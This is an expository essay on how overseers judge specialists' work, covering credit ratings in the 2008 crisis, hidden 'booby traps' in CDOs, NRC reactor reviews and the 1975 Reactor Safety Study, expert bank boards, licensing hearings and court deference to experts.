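Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. In 2007, it downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer loans, including 14% of those first rated AAA. Of 30 such tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 fell from AAA to junk. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. The Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that these mass downgrades helped cause the collapse of the subprime market.

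Downgrades are changes of opinion, and the eventual losses were less uniform than the downgrades. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) tracked mortgage securities issued without government backing in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*. By the end of 2013, AAA subprime securities had lost an average of only 0.42% of their principal, less than the 2.2% for AAA securities made from prime mortgages. Losses on the whole market were less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of its value before the crisis, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*.

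These figures don't show that the agencies' ratings were sound. Ospina and Uhlig accept that even 0.42% is a lot for a AAA security, and the average for securities issued since 1987 can be low even if those sold just before the crash did much worse. They also studied mortgage securities, not the CDOs built from them. Their results fit the simulation fairly well, since in the simulation the senior tranches of ordinary pools could survive a large error in the default rate and the re-pooled ones could not. An index of BBB subprime securities, the kind of middle tranche that went into CDOs, had fallen to about 5 cents on the dollar by August 2008. Prices in a panic can overstate losses, but a CDO made of such tranches had little chance of avoiding heavy losses.

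### Bad assets that no feasible computation can find

Better estimates of default rates would have helped in 2008, but they might not have been enough against a dishonest seller. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) showed that a seller could cheat even buyers who knew the default rates exactly and could see every product on the market.

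In their model, loans come in classes, such as loans to people with similar credit scores in one state. Loans in good classes default half the time, independently of loans in other classes. A few classes are "lemons", whose loans always default, and only the seller knows which classes these are. The seller puts the loans into many CDOs, each with loans from many classes. In the simplest version, a CDO pays a fixed sum, or nothing if too many of its loans default.

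Suppose one of these CDOs holds 100 loans and pays unless more than 65 default. If all the loans are good, about 50 default, with a standard deviation of 5, and the CDO fails about one time in a thousand. If the seller puts in 30 lemons, the expected number of defaults rises to 65 and the CDO fails nearly half the time. In a larger pool, a smaller proportion of lemons has the same effect, because the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the pool's size. For example, 300 lemons are enough in a pool of 10,000 loans with a limit of 5,150 defaults.

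A dishonest seller therefore concentrates the lemons in some of the CDOs, which Arora and colleagues call a booby trap. To find it, a buyer has to look for a group of CDOs that draw unusually often on the same group of classes. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible group one by one, but no real buyer could, because there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose just 20 classes out of 1,000.

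Faster methods catch some traps. The theorem depends on the assumption that, for traps in a certain size range, no method can tell a trapped set of CDOs from a random one in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Telling them apart is known as the densest subgraph problem, and some computer scientists have proposed basing encryption on its difficulty. Under this assumption, an honest seller also has no obvious way to prove that there is no trap.

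The damage depends on the type of product. Let N be the number of classes, M the number of CDOs and D the number of loans in each. Leaving out constant factors, n lemon classes cost buyers the following amounts, with an example for N = 4,000, M = 1,000 and D = 100:

| Product | Buyer can rule out a trap | Buyer cannot rule out a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Loans sold directly | n | n |
| All-or-nothing CDO | n × N/(M√D) = 0.4n | n × √(N/M) = 2n |
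| Ordinary senior tranche | n × N/(MD) = 0.04n | n × √(N/(MD)) = 0.2n |

In the example, a trap makes an all-or-nothing CDO worse for buyers than the loans themselves. An ordinary senior tranche, which pays out whatever is left after defaults, still protects buyers, but only a fifth as well as it could.

The theorem does not show that any bank did this. Real sellers don't assign loans to CDOs at random, and results about how costs grow as a market gets larger may be of little use in judging a particular deal. Arora and colleagues extended the proof to a more realistic model of defaults, but they admit testing it against historical data would be difficult, partly because there is no public record of all the trades.

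The known allegations involve simpler methods. A shorter version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes the SEC's allegation that Goldman Sachs let an investor who was betting against a CDO help choose its mortgages. Two banks that bought tranches lost almost $1 billion. They did not know how the mortgages had been chosen, so hiding the problem required no advanced mathematics. The rating agencies ran fairly simple simulations and did not search for traps, so the limits of computation probably had little to do with their failure.

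The result is more useful as a warning about the limits of inspection, even when an inspector sees everything and has the right model. It may be easier to regulate how sellers build a product than to inspect it. Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, showed that the problem disappears if sellers must build their derivatives in a certain form.

### Whether the agencies could not judge or were paid not to

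There is good evidence that the agencies did not understand what they were rating. Moody's admitted in May 2008 that it had mistakenly given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of products because of a bug in one of its models. Weill (2010), in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, told the crisis commission that in early 2007 Moody's believed its mortgage securities had enough protection against losses. He had led the team that monitored those ratings, so he had a reason to say this. But some of the banks that created the securities seem to have believed it too. Merrill Lynch's senior managers were surprised to find that their firm held billions of dollars of supposedly super-safe tranches, which then lost billions.

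There is also good evidence that some analysts knew the ratings were unreliable. When the SEC examined the agencies in 2008, it found a message in which an analyst complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk and that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A manager at the same agency hoped that everyone would be rich and retired before the "house of cards" fell. The Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that analysts at Moody's and S&P knew about falling lending standards and poor-quality loans, and that accurate ratings would have reduced both companies' profits.

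Payment by sellers cannot be the whole explanation, because companies also pay for ratings of their ordinary bonds. In 2005 a committee of central bankers concluded that the conflict of interest was no worse for structured products, since concern for its reputation would keep an agency honest in both markets. The researchers Joseph Mason and Joshua Rosner disagreed in 2007, arguing that the agencies had to work so closely with the banks on these products that they effectively joined the sales team.

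The two explanations probably worked together. Coval and colleagues suggest that the agencies should have treated default rates and correlations as uncertain, which would have meant far fewer AAA ratings. An agency that did this alone would have risked losing customers to its competitors, so the agencies had little reason to find out how fragile their models were. The analysts who rated deals they doubted failed to act on what they knew. Most investors, and the regulators who built ratings into capital rules, seem not to have understood the risk, because they relied on the agencies to judge it.

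### What reform changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, so they could no longer use a rating as a substitute for judging a security's risk. It also created an office within the SEC to oversee the rating agencies. But it did little about the conflict of interest, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported, and sellers still pay for most ratings.

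The Senate subcommittee proposed that the SEC rank the agencies by how accurate their ratings had been. This would give an agency some reason to be strict, though it can take years to find out that a AAA rating was wrong. The subcommittee also noted that the law bars the SEC from reviewing the substance of the agencies' models. The SEC can punish an agency for departing from its own published method, but it cannot order the agency to use a better one.

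## Giving the overseer experts of its own: reactor safety reviews and company boards

The sellers of mortgage securities paid the experts whom buyers relied on. An overseer can avoid that conflict by employing its own experts, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two groups of them. Its technical staff first review an application. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the panel of outside specialists that can advise but not decide, then questions the staff and advises the commissioners. The committee's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, is an example of this advice. The committee wrote it after closed subcommittee sessions and a discussion with the staff at its July meeting.

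A commissioner who cannot redo the engineering can still see where two groups of engineers disagree, and ask why. The second group is most useful when it admits what nobody knows. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, traces the committee back to 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up a panel under the physicist Edward Teller. The panel wanted an empty zone around every reactor, with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor at the Hanford weapons site needed five miles. The panel said it could not recommend less, given what was then known. But the zones extended past the boundaries of even a site as remote as Hanford, and the country wanted the plutonium, so the reactors kept running while the panel looked for other reasons to be confident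 in their safety.

The AEC was also free to ignore its advisers. In 1956 the committee found "insufficient information" to conclude that Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned about 30 miles from Detroit, could operate safely. The AEC, whose chairman had already promised to attend the groundbreaking, granted the construction permit anyway, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). Years later, a fault in the cooling system melted 2 of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies. No radiation escaped, and the incident did not seriously test the plant's other protections, so it is weak evidence that the permit was a mistake.

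### When the reviewers come from one small profession

Few people know reactors well enough to review one, and most of them learned the work from reactor manufacturers, power companies, national laboratories, the navy or the NRC itself. A reviewer may have worked for the company whose design she is reviewing, or may hope to. Conflict-of-interest rules can catch many of these cases.

Shared training is harder to deal with, because even honest reviewers may overlook the same things. Suppose the NRC's staff and the committee, each working alone, would miss one serious flaw in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one flaw in 100 gets past both. If half of each group's misses come from assumptions that both groups learned in training, about five in 100 do. The committee then catches only about half of what the staff miss, instead of nine-tenths, and the commissioners can't easily tell which case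 they are in.

### How a fault tree works

Reactor engineers face the same problem with backup equipment, and for a long time they dealt with it without calculating probabilities. Regulators listed "credible" accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe or a loss of outside power, and designers had to show that the plant could survive each one. Designers did not have to plan for events left off the list, such as a meteor strike. This approach produced sturdy plants, but regulators could not use it to work out how likely a meltdown was or which of a plant's thousands of parts deserved the most attention.

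Probabilistic risk assessment tries to answer both questions by combining the failure probabilities of parts and people, using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leak, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree traces each of those failures back to its causes to work out its probability. If any one of several causes is enough, the analyst uses an "or" gate and, for rare events, adds their probabilities. If all of them must happen together, the analyst uses an "and" gate and multiplies.

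Take an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor alone, and one electricity supply. The system fails if the supply fails or if both pumps fail. Say that each pump fails once in 1,000 demands and the supply once in 100,000. If the pumps fail independently, then

P(both pumps fail) = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

P(system fails) = 0.000001 + 0.00001 = 0.000011.

On these figures, the pumps fail together once in a million demands but the whole system fails about once in 91,000, so the electricity supply is the weak point.

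But a pair of pumps may break down because the same technician maintained both of them wrongly, an example that Bartel gives of a common-cause failure. Suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps. The other 95% are independent, so

P(both pumps fail) = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.000051.

This is about 50 times as high as before. (The formula for two loans in a pool gives practically the same answer with a correlation of 0.05.) The pumps are now a bigger danger than the electricity supply, and the whole system fails about once in 16,000 demands. Adding more pumps of the same kind hardly helps if the shared cause disables all of them:

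| Number of pumps | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 20,000 |

A pump of a different make, with a different maintenance crew, would help much more.

The event tree then combines the system with the events that require it. If a leak that needs emergency cooling happens once every 100 years, a leak and a cooling failure will coincide about once in 1.6 million years. An analyst who assumed the pumps were independent would have said once in 9 million. The 5% is also hard to measure. These pumps should have a shared failure only about once in 20,000 demands, so engineers may have to guess the most important number from very few cases.

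### The 1975 reactor safety study

Engineers had been trying to calculate the risk of a meltdown since 1953, when General Electric's head of statistics at Hanford proposed working through the chain of small failures that could lead to a disaster. After eight months, the company found that it could not get realistic results, partly because its statisticians did not know reactors and its engineers did not know statistics. In 1965 an AEC contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident at between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first catastrophe. The AEC recognised that the estimate was absurd and that much of the error came from common-cause failures.

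The AEC had wanted those probabilities to soften the findings of its own accident studies. Its 1957 study of a worst-case accident had projected alarming consequences, and a 1965 update projected even worse ones because new reactors were larger. The AEC did not publish the update. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the AEC refused but committed to a new study. To give that study some independence, it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it with Saul Levine of the AEC. Rasmussen warned at the outset that the results might be very inaccurate.

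He and Levine had a team of more than 50 people, $3 million and three years. Their *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known as WASH-1400, came out in October 1975. The team analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to the whole American industry. The study found that a meltdown was more likely than most engineers had thought, but that most meltdowns would do less harm. It also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes were more important than the sudden rupture of a large coolant pipe, the accident on which designers had concentrated.

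The public heard a simpler message. While the study was still a draft, the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as being dealt four of a kind at poker twice. The NRC, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, announced that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of a fatal injury from a reactor accident. The executive summary compared estimates for a kind of accident that had never happened with the repeatedly measured risks of plane crashes, fires and earthquakes. The NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, writes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that some AEC officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe.

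### The Lewis review

In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that dealt with nuclear power, told the NRC that many people believed the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. He asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead commissioned a technical review from seven experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group spent a year on the review and took evidence from NRC staff, industry and critics.

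In September 1978, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the study's method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. But they could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and they were certain that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. The study lacked data, handled common-cause failures poorly and in places used incorrect statistical methods. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study claimed.

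Other errors made reactors look less safe than they were. The study often used cautious values where the truth was uncertain, as regulators tend to. It also gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as they had during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Because the errors ran in both directions, the NRC could not correct the result by adding a safety margin.

Lewis and colleagues also found the study so hard to follow that other experts had struggled to check it. The NRC had announced in 1975 that the study team had carefully considered more than 1,800 pages of comments, but the reviewers found that the team had ignored or evaded some of the good ones. They also thought the executive summary described the study badly, and Lewis told the commissioners that the summary read like a public statement that reactors were safe.

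One reviewer, Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, added in a footnote that he was not sure the method could ever show with confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established. Experience establishes little about rare accidents. For example, 300 reactor-years without a meltdown rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 100 reactor-years. Any lower estimate depends on the model, including the modelers' guesses about what the pumps have in common.

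The NRC accepted the criticism. In January, its chairman sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979). The commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the summary and said they no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable, but they still supported wider use of the method. They told staff not to base any decision mainly on the study's probabilities, but allowed them to use the probabilities to compare two designs, since many errors affect both equally. Staff also had to find out how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study, and to include the Lewis review with every copy of the study they gave out.

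In practice the staff became wary of the method altogether, and one senior official later recalled a "chilling effect". This lasted only about two months, until the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. That accident involved a small loss of coolant and operators' mistakes, which was the kind of accident the study had emphasised, and the official investigations called for more risk assessment. In 1990 the NRC published a study of five plants that used 15 more years of data. Its results were similar to those of 1975, though the plants looked somewhat safer. In 1995 the commissioners adopted a policy of using the method in all their work as far as the data allowed. They kept the older principle of defence in depth, which requires several independent barriers so that no single error or failure can cause an accident.

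### What the second group of experts added

Laypeople had already noticed part of the problem. Udall could see that the summary sounded too certain, and people without engineering degrees can ask whether a study's authors have answered their critics. The new summary he asked for would have sounded less certain, but it would have rested on the same calculations.

The reviewers told the commissioners which parts of the study to keep. Without that advice, commissioners who had lost faith in the summary could have made the mistake of either defending the whole study or dropping it. Robert Budnitz, one of the seven reviewers, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important type of accident and that its frequencies were more or less right. If he is correct, the 1975 estimates were good but the confidence in them was not justified, a problem that is very hard to see without redoing some of the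 statistics.

The reviewers also found that the NRC had not changed its research or regulation enough to reflect the study's most useful results, which identified small leaks, operators' errors and minor disturbances as major sources of risk. The commissioners had meanwhile praised the study in public for its reassuring estimate of the total risk.

Budnitz's career shows how small the profession was. In August 1978, a month before the group submitted its report, he became deputy director of the NRC's research office, which Levine, the joint leader of the original study, had run since at least 1976. The appointment does not seem to have softened the review, which was harsh, but someone who saw only the list of names would have had reason to worry. It probably helped that the NRC had chosen members with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, and that von Hippel could publish his dissent.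 Lewis wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group.

### Narrowing the committee's work

The NRC is now reducing how much its permanent outside reviewers examine. Executive Order 14300, which cut the ACRS to its legal minimum in 2025, also limits the committee's licensing reviews to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The committee began applying this limit almost at once and was announcing a shorter agenda by June 2025, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Experts Meet, Ditch the Dull Reviews* (2025), a summary of an official meeting notice.

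The rule that the NRC announced in November 2026 writes the change into its regulations. The most detailed account is Gayed (2026), *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, from an investment newsletter that strongly favours the rule. The NRC expects 85 applications to extend the licences of existing reactors, and the committee will no longer review them automatically. It will also stop reviewing the NRC's safety research every three years, and its reviews will no longer cover security, emergency planning outside the plant or routine radiation protection. It will need the commissioners' approval to begin a general safety study of its own. Until now it could start one itself, and could require the commissioners to respond within 90 days when it recommended a new rule.

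The rule is due to take effect on 1 February 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December 2026 and has to withdraw it. The announcement describes the rule as focusing the committee's expertise, but the NRC's list of planned rules uses the blunter title "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions".

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the committee will be most useful on new designs and serious safety questions, and that the change will help the NRC make timely decisions. Newsroom America reported that the committee's own chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. Outside the administration, Longstreth and colleagues warn that too much restructuring could damage public confidence in the NRC, but they still recommend that the committee concentrate on novel and high-risk issues. The staff already review every licence extension, and if the committee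 rarely finds anything the staff missed, its time is better spent on reactors nobody has built before.

Licence extensions account for little of the saving, however. Gayed reports the NRC's estimate that skipping the committee's review saves 87.5 hours of work per extension, or about 7,400 hours for all 85. Ending the reviews of safety research saves 73,100 hours, nearly ten times as much. Those reviews gave outsiders a chance to ask whether the NRC was studying the right dangers, an area where the Lewis group had found the NRC's work deficient.

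The word "novel" is also a problem, because a committee that looks mainly at new technology is less likely to discover overlooked risks in old reactors. The 1975 study's most valuable finding was that ordinary events, such as small leaks and operators' mistakes, mattered more than the spectacular accident everyone was preparing for. If the committee needs permission to open a general study, it will also find it harder to examine a question that the commissioners have overlooked or would prefer to avoid. The commissioners can still ask for its advice on an unusual licence extension, but only if someone notices that the case is unusual.

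Other critics are more worried about who controls the NRC. In February, Camacho interviewed former chairs and safety advocates for *How the NRC lost its independence* (2026). They objected that the White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules before the public sees them, and that the president settles any disagreement between the two. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, said that an agency in that position is not independent. The White House replied that the old regulatory regime had stifled nuclear energy for decades. The critics were not discussing the advisory committee, but if they are right, outside reviewers matter more than before, because the NRC's staff and commissioners are under the same political pressure. However, the commissioners appoint the committee's members, so its independence is also limited.

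Congress may yet change the arrangement. In September 2026 a House committee unanimously advanced six bills on nuclear regulation, which cover independent technical review among other subjects (Finan, 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*).

### Whether expert directors make companies safer

A company's board oversees specialists but has no technical staff of its own, though it can recruit directors who know the business. Research on banks in the 2008 crisis gives conflicting evidence on whether this helps.

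Harald Hau and Marcel Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, studied the careers of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks. A German supervisory board appoints and monitors a bank's managers but does not run the bank. Hau and Thum scored the members on their education and their experience in finance and management, and found that banks with more competent boards lost less in the crisis. State-owned banks had less experienced boards than private ones, but state ownership could also have led to losses in other ways, for instance if regional politicians pushed their banks to expand. With only 29 banks, it is difficult to separate the effect of state ownership from that of board competence.

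Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014) found nearly the opposite in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*. They studied the independent directors of American banks, meaning those who were not also managers. Banks where more of these directors had a background in finance took more risk before the crisis, measured from either balance sheets or share prices. These banks performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. The researchers tested whether this was because powerful chief executives had picked friendly experts to approve risky plans, and found that it did not account for the results. They think the expert directors supported the risks because they expected shareholders to gain.

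The two studies may both be right. They measure different things, since Hau and Thum counted management experience and education as well as finance, and they probably cover different ranges of skill. Giving a board its first directors who can follow a discussion of mortgage securities may prevent some blunders, while adding another financier to a board that already has several may mainly make it more comfortable with complicated bets. Directors' duties also matter. An American bank's directors work for shareholders, who keep the profits from a successful gamble but can lose no more than their investment, while lenders and taxpayers may bear the rest of the losses if it fails. A director who understands such a gamble perfectly may therefore vote for it, because expertise helps a board judge risk without giving it a regulator's reasons to limit that risk.

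Neither study shows that expertise caused the results. Banks choose their directors, and a bank that plans to trade complex securities has good reason to recruit people who understand them. The German losses and the American crisis results also come from a single crisis, in which nearly everyone who had taken a particular kind of risk lost money. If house prices had kept rising for a few more years, the American banks with expert directors might have looked well governed.

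Hospital boards often have a more basic problem. For *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (2010), Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed the board chairs of 1,000 American hospitals. Fewer than half named quality of care as one of their board's top two priorities, and only a minority of boards had received any training in it. Among the hospitals that did worst on standard measures of care, no chair who replied thought the hospital was worse than average, and 58% thought it was better. They could have checked this without any medical training, by comparing their hospital's results with those of others. Boards of the best hospitals paid much more attention to quality, perhaps because attentive boards improve care, or perhaps because directors enjoy discussing quality when the results are good.

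## Judging the reasons and the procedure instead of the work

An overseer can also leave the technical answer to the specialists and check how they reached it. A judge who cannot work out whether buried nuclear waste will leak can still make a regulator explain why it expects no leak, publish its evidence, treat similar cases alike and answer its critics. The method's weakness is that specialists can give careful reasons for a wrong conclusion.

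### How a reactor licensing hearing works

People who live near a proposed reactor can ask the NRC for a hearing on the application. An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board of three judges runs the hearing. According to the NRC, the judges are usually a lawyer with experience of hearings and two experts in the science or engineering in dispute. The applicant carries the burden of proof, so it should lose if the evidence is evenly balanced.

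That burden helps opponents only after they persuade the board to admit a "contention", a specific objection to the application. They have to identify what they dispute, explain why it matters to the licence and point to supporting facts or expert opinion. A general fear of accidents is not enough. Hearings became longer in the years after the Three Mile Island accident. In response, the NRC re-examined these requirements and made them stricter in 1989.

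Opponents usually cannot challenge the NRC's regulations in a hearing. The NRC presumes that a plant is safe if it complies with them. A neighbour who thinks a regulation is too weak must show that something unusual about the plant makes the regulation inadequate there. Clancy (1980), in *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, objected that this bound people who may never have heard about the regulation while the NRC was writing it. NRC staff could also classify a problem as "generic", meaning that it affected many plants, and study it separately while the NRC kept licensing those plants. Before the second reactor at Three Mile Island began commercial operation, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended more work on how various accidents might unfold. The staff classified the question as generic, which took it out of the licensing process.

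Few objections make it through every stage. When the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey applied to renew its licence, citizens' groups criticised its plans for detecting corrosion in a safety structure. The board rejected several of their contentions, admitted one and eventually ruled against it. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, reports that the NRC expects about 15 proceedings a year to attract hearing requests, boards to grant requests in about 60% of them, and about a third to reach a hearing on the evidence. Opponents who are not admitted as parties also lose most of their access to the courts. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that people whom the NRC had refused to admit could contest the refusal but not the licence itself.

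### What "reasonable assurance" means

The Atomic Energy Act requires adequate protection of the public, and the NRC's regulations require "reasonable assurance" that a plant will not endanger public health and safety. Courts treat the two phrases as equivalent. Neither phrase means zero risk or specifies a numerical limit.

In 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, gave Congress a working definition, which Clancy quotes. Under this definition, nuclear power should add only negligibly to the risks people already face, and be no riskier than other affordable ways of making electricity on a large scale, or than going without the electricity. It should also leave future generations with no more risk than the present one accepts. An engineer can estimate how the risks of a reactor compare with those of a coal plant, but cannot calculate how much risk people ought to accept. The phrase "reasonable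 assurance" covers both judgements, and Congress left both to the NRC.

The assurance could also rest on work not yet done. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the construction permit for Fermi 1, the reactor near Detroit that the advisory committee had doubted. It ruled that the government could let construction start before deciding whether the plant would be safe to run. Critics later argued that regulators would find it hard to refuse an operating licence to a finished plant. An appeals court replied in 1979 that this might be true in some cases, but that the court could not presume the NRC would neglect its duty.

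Clancy describes how little the standard could require when nobody objected. In 1978 a board reviewed the planned Yellow Creek plant in Mississippi. One generic problem was that a reactor might fail to shut down automatically when something went wrong, and an NRC report that April had questioned whether shutdown systems were reliable enough. The board noticed that the staff had not described the problem as fully as the NRC's own rulings required. But no opponent was there to press the point, so the board took a definition from a 1973 report and declared the requirement satisfied. It also said it had not checked whether the staff's reasons for licensing despite such problems were correct. The board had technical members and had seen the gap, so this looks more like a failure to act than a failure to understand.

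In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days, and operators had to stop the reactor by hand. The NRC required extra protection the following year.

### Faster hearings

A new NRC rule took effect on 3 December 2026. It sets target lengths of 262 days for hearings on the most complex applications, 217 for most licence renewals and 147 to 162 for the simplest changes. Opponents still have 60 days to request a hearing in complex cases, but the deadline in other cases has been cut from 60 days to 45 or 30. The rule does not raise the standard for admitting a contention, and the NRC dropped a plan to make opponents submit more evidence at the start. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the rule preserves public participation, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*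 (2026).

Hearings will now normally start as soon as a board agrees to consider an objection, instead of after the NRC's staff finish their technical review. An early hearing may find a flaw while it is still cheap to fix. But opponents will often have to argue their case before they can read the staff's full analysis, which may be the best independent account of the design's weaknesses. They can raise new objections later if new information appears. The NRC's March proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), proposed that objections arriving after a set date meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record.

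Oral hearings are also no longer the default, which continues a long move away from courtroom methods. The NRC has argued that trial-type procedures are rarely essential to a good record and often make cases slow and expensive. That may be true of most cases, but cross-examination can show at once that an expert has no answer to a question, whereas a witness can prepare a written answer with lawyers.

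### How far courts check the regulator

Federal appeals judges have much less technical help than a licensing board, and in the 1970s they disagreed about how to review agencies' technical decisions. Some wanted to study the science closely enough to judge whether an agency's conclusion was reasonable. Others preferred to require better procedures and let the agency reach its own conclusion.

The Supreme Court restricted the second approach in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had challenged a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel because it could not demand documents or cross-examine the government's witnesses. An appeals court agreed that the procedures were inadequate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that judges generally cannot make agencies add procedures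 beyond those the law requires. If they could, agencies would protect themselves by holding something like a full trial for every rule. In a related case, the lower court had wanted an advisory committee to explain its safety concerns in terms a layperson could follow, and the Supreme Court found no legal basis for that either. The Court called such rulings "judicial intervention run riot", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee*.

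The Court had not decided whether the evidence supported the rule. That question came back to it in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983). The NRC had told licensing boards to assume that certain nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment once in permanent storage (the "zero release" assumption). The plan was to bury the waste in salt beds and seal them. Environmental Law Reporter (1983) records one critic's complaint that the assumption meant no impact on humans for at least 250,000 years. The appeals court rejected the rule because it kept the uncertainty about storage out of individual licensing decisions.

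The Supreme Court restored the rule by eight votes to none. The NRC had disclosed the uncertainties and explained why they were too small to affect the decision on any one plant. Other figures in the same table were deliberately pessimistic, which could offset some optimism about storage. The NRC was also making predictions at the frontiers of science, where the Court said judges must generally be at their "most deferential". The justices therefore checked whether the NRC had considered the uncertainty, without trying to find out whether salt would hold the waste.

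Experience has still not settled that. The United States has no permanent repository for waste from commercial reactors. In 2014 a drum of military waste burst in a salt repository in New Mexico, and a small amount of radiation escaped to the surface. The repository had not yet been sealed, so the accident is weak evidence about sealed storage, but it involved the kind of packing mistake that geological studies of salt would not have predicted.

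*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a different kind of deference. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In *Loper Bright*, a dispute over whether herring boat owners had to pay for government observers, the Court overturned *Chevron* and told judges to interpret the law for themselves. The Court reasoned that courts, not agencies, have special skill in resolving legal ambiguities.

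Under the decision, judges still defer to agencies on facts and policy, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. The decision therefore matters less for reactor safety than for many other subjects. The NRC had rarely needed *Chevron* to defend its decisions, according to *Up & Atom*, a blog by the law firm Morgan Lewis, and a phrase as broad as "adequate protection" leaves the agency wide discretion. In 2025, in a case about a railway in Utah, the Court again told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews.

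### Doctors' opinions and patients' decisions

English judges face a similar problem when patients sue doctors. In 1954 John Bolam fractured his pelvis during electroconvulsive therapy, which causes a seizure. His doctor had not given him a drug to relax his muscles. Doctors disagreed about using these drugs, which reduced the risk of fractures but carried a small risk of death. Bolam sued the hospital and lost. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

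The *Bolam* test spares a court from choosing between two schools of medicine, but it can protect a bad practice that enough respectable doctors share. Judges sometimes rejected such a practice. In *Hucks v Cole* (1968), a doctor had not given penicillin to a new mother with infected sores, and she developed septicaemia. Several experts said they would have done the same. The Court of Appeal still found him negligent, because the danger was grave, penicillin was an easy way to avoid it, and there was no good reason to withhold it.

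The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made this a general principle in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, suffered brain damage in hospital after he stopped breathing and his heart failed. A doctor had not come when nurses called her. She said she would not have inserted a breathing tube anyway, so the court had to decide whether leaving it out would have been negligent. Five experts said that any competent doctor would have inserted one, and three disagreed. The Lords held that a judge can reject expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis, but expected this to happen rarely. They found that the three experts' view met this standard, because inserting a tube has dangers for a small child and Patrick had recovered quickly from earlier attacks, so his family lost the case.

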